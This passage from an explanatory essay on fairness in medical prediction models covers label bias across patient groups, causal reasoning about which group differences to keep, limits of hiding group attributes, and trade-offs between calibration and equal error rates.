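where the sum runs over the groups a. If the image clearly reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including the wrong rule for a group with wrong labels. If it doesn't, every group gets the same mixture of the rules.

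Suppose that doctors fail to diagnose a quarter of the sick people in one group. A patient in that group with a true 60% chance of disease then appears to have a 45% chance, and a model that has learned a separate rule for the group predicts "healthy". If the model can't identify the group and the two groups are the same size, the apparent chance is 52.5%, and the model still predicts "sick".

Jones and Glocker tested this by marking a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, then measuring accuracy on correctly labelled images. The AUC for identifying the group ranged from 64% (sex from photographs of the retina) to 99% (sex from chest X-rays). Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where this AUC was below 90%, and above that level the losses for the mislabelled group grew. This fits the theory, but the combinations above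 90% were exactly those that used chest X-rays, so some other property of the X-ray datasets could have contributed.

### Which differences should a model use?

Alignment methods are designed to remove differences between groups. This makes sense if the difference comes from a camera, but a difference between groups of people can also be a good reason for different predictions. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) separate these cases using causal diagrams, which show what affects what. In the simplest diagram for a medical scan, the disease affects both the label and certain features of the image, while the patient's group affects only other features. The features that reveal the group therefore add nothing to a prediction based on the features that the disease causes.

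An additional arrow from the group makes group information useful for predicting the recorded label. For each such arrow, the table gives an example of a difference to keep and an example of one to remove.

| The group affects | Difference to keep | Difference to remove |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Age increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease | Unequal access to skin clinics changes how common a disease seems in each racial group |
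| How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than others |
| How people label it | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | A language model labels medical reports less accurately in one language than in another |

Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference between groups would still exist if the model were used in an unbiased setting. If it would, ordinary training is usually appropriate, and the model may even need the group as an input. For example, hiding age from a model for Alzheimer's disease would make its predictions worse. If the difference would disappear, the remedy depends on the kind of difference. Balancing the data or hiding the group may correct a misleading difference in how common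 the disease is, whereas inconsistent labels may require relabelling. For misleading differences in how a disease looks, Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except better data.

The training data can't determine which column a difference belongs in, because different causes can produce the same data. In the earlier label-shift example, 10% of patients in one group and 50% in the other are sick, so the same symptom means a 50% chance of being sick in the first group and a 90% chance in the second. If the cause is biological, a model should keep this difference. But the disease may be equally common in both groups, with healthy members of the second group rarely getting an appointment. If the clinic then opens to everyone, the correct figure is 50% for both groups, and a model that predicts 90% for the second will diagnose too many people.

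Jones and Glocker use this reasoning to prove a limit on hiding the group. They call group-free features effective if the features leave out information that ordinary training would have used, and harmless if the features keep everything that helps predict the labels in the test data. With unlimited data, ordinary training uses group information only if it helps predict the training labels. If the test data have the same distribution, that information helps there too, so removing it does harm. Group-free features can therefore be both effective and harmless only when the test data have a different distribution from the training data. They offer this as the reason benchmarks such as *MEDFAIR* found no consistent advantage over ordinary training. The proof is about ideal models, so hiding the group could still help with a small dataset by reducing overfitting.

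In tests on data with the training bias removed, hiding the group raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group when images clearly revealed the group, but lowered it for both groups when they didn't. Results also varied a lot with the kind of bias.

Treating groups as domains doesn't require treating the differences between them as a nuisance. The domain literature also includes methods that preserve differences by giving each group its own parameters. But the comparison doesn't determine which kind of method to use for a particular difference, because that depends on what causes the difference and on ethics.

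Some health differences between demographic groups are medically real even though they result from injustice. Cui notes that chronic stress from hardship or discrimination can contribute to high blood pressure, heart disease and diabetes. A model that ignored the resulting difference in risk would miss people who are ill. One solution is to record the causes, such as income and living conditions, so that race no longer has to stand in for them. Hanna and colleagues describe a similar change in public health, where researchers increasingly study the effects of racism instead of race. Cui warns, however, that existing records of social conditions often contain errors, which can introduce new biases.

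Making a model more stable across domains can also make it more dependent on a group attribute. In Singh and colleagues' flu simulation, the adaptation method dropped temperature because some sites measured it better than others. It relied instead on exposure risk and age group, whose relationship to flu was the same at every site. This presumably explains why the method widened the gap between children's and adults' error rates.

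### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

Ordinary domain adaptation succeeds if the model works well in every domain. When the domains are groups of people, a model can be equally accurate for each group but make very different errors. In a hypothetical example, a model gives each of 600 older and 600 younger patients a risk score of either 80% or 20%, and doctors treat everyone who scores 80%.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
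|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 300, of whom 240 are sick | 100, of whom 80 are sick |
| Score of 20% | 300, of whom 60 are sick | 500, of whom 100 are sick |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sick patients missed | 20% | 56% |
| Healthy patients treated | 20% | 5% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, which means that 80% of the patients with a score of 80% are sick, as are 20% of those with a score of 20%. Accuracy is also equal across the groups, but a sick young patient is almost three times as likely to go untreated as a sick old one.

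*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a counterpart, for risk scores, of Chouldechova's theorem about yes-or-no predictions. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, sick people have the same average score in both groups, and so do healthy people. When base rates differ, only perfect predictions can meet all three, as a short calculation shows. Let p be a group's base rate, s the average score of its sick members and h that of its healthy members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

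p · s + (1 − p) · h = p

h = (1 − s) · p/(1 − p)

When the average score in each group equals the group's base rate, and the base rates differ, sick people can have the same average score in both groups and healthy people can too only if the model never makes a mistake, scoring every sick person 100% and every healthy person 0%. If sick people have an average score of 80% in both groups, for example, healthy people have an average score of 20% in a group with a base rate of 50%, but 5% in a group with a base rate of 20%.

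In the example with older and younger patients, doctors could equalize the share of sick patients they miss by also treating some young patients with a score of 20%. To find 64 more sick patients, they would have to treat 320 people, 256 of whom are healthy. This may be worthwhile if the treatment is a course of tablets, but a very bad choice if it is surgery.

The harm an error does may also depend on which group bears it. Hanna and colleagues object that common fairness measures treat groups as interchangeable, although society does not treat them equally. A missed diagnosis may do more harm in a group whose members can't easily get a second opinion. A designer can give that group's errors more weight in training, but has to justify the weight on grounds other than accuracy.

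### From predicted risk to benefit

Perhaps the people who build a model should provide accurate risk estimates and leave these decisions to others. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends treating a fair model and just decisions as separate aims. Developers can check calibration without knowing how anyone will use a score, and sometimes there is no fixed rule to examine because a doctor weighs the score with other evidence. The separation also lets a hospital change its threshold without retraining the model.

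The comparison with domains works less well when a score triggers a decision automatically, as it did for patients above the 97th percentile in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. A risk score also doesn't measure which patients would benefit most from a programme, which a hospital needs to know when it allocates help. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding these patients is a problem of cause and effect, which health systems avoid by assuming that those with the greatest needs benefit most.

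That assumption can fail even if every prediction is right. If a programme lowers one patient's risk of a hospital stay from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%, the second benefits five times as much, but a ranking by risk puts the first patient ahead. If one group tends to benefit more than another, a model that is equally accurate for each group could still send help to the group that gains less from it. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare similar patients within each group who did and did not join the programme.
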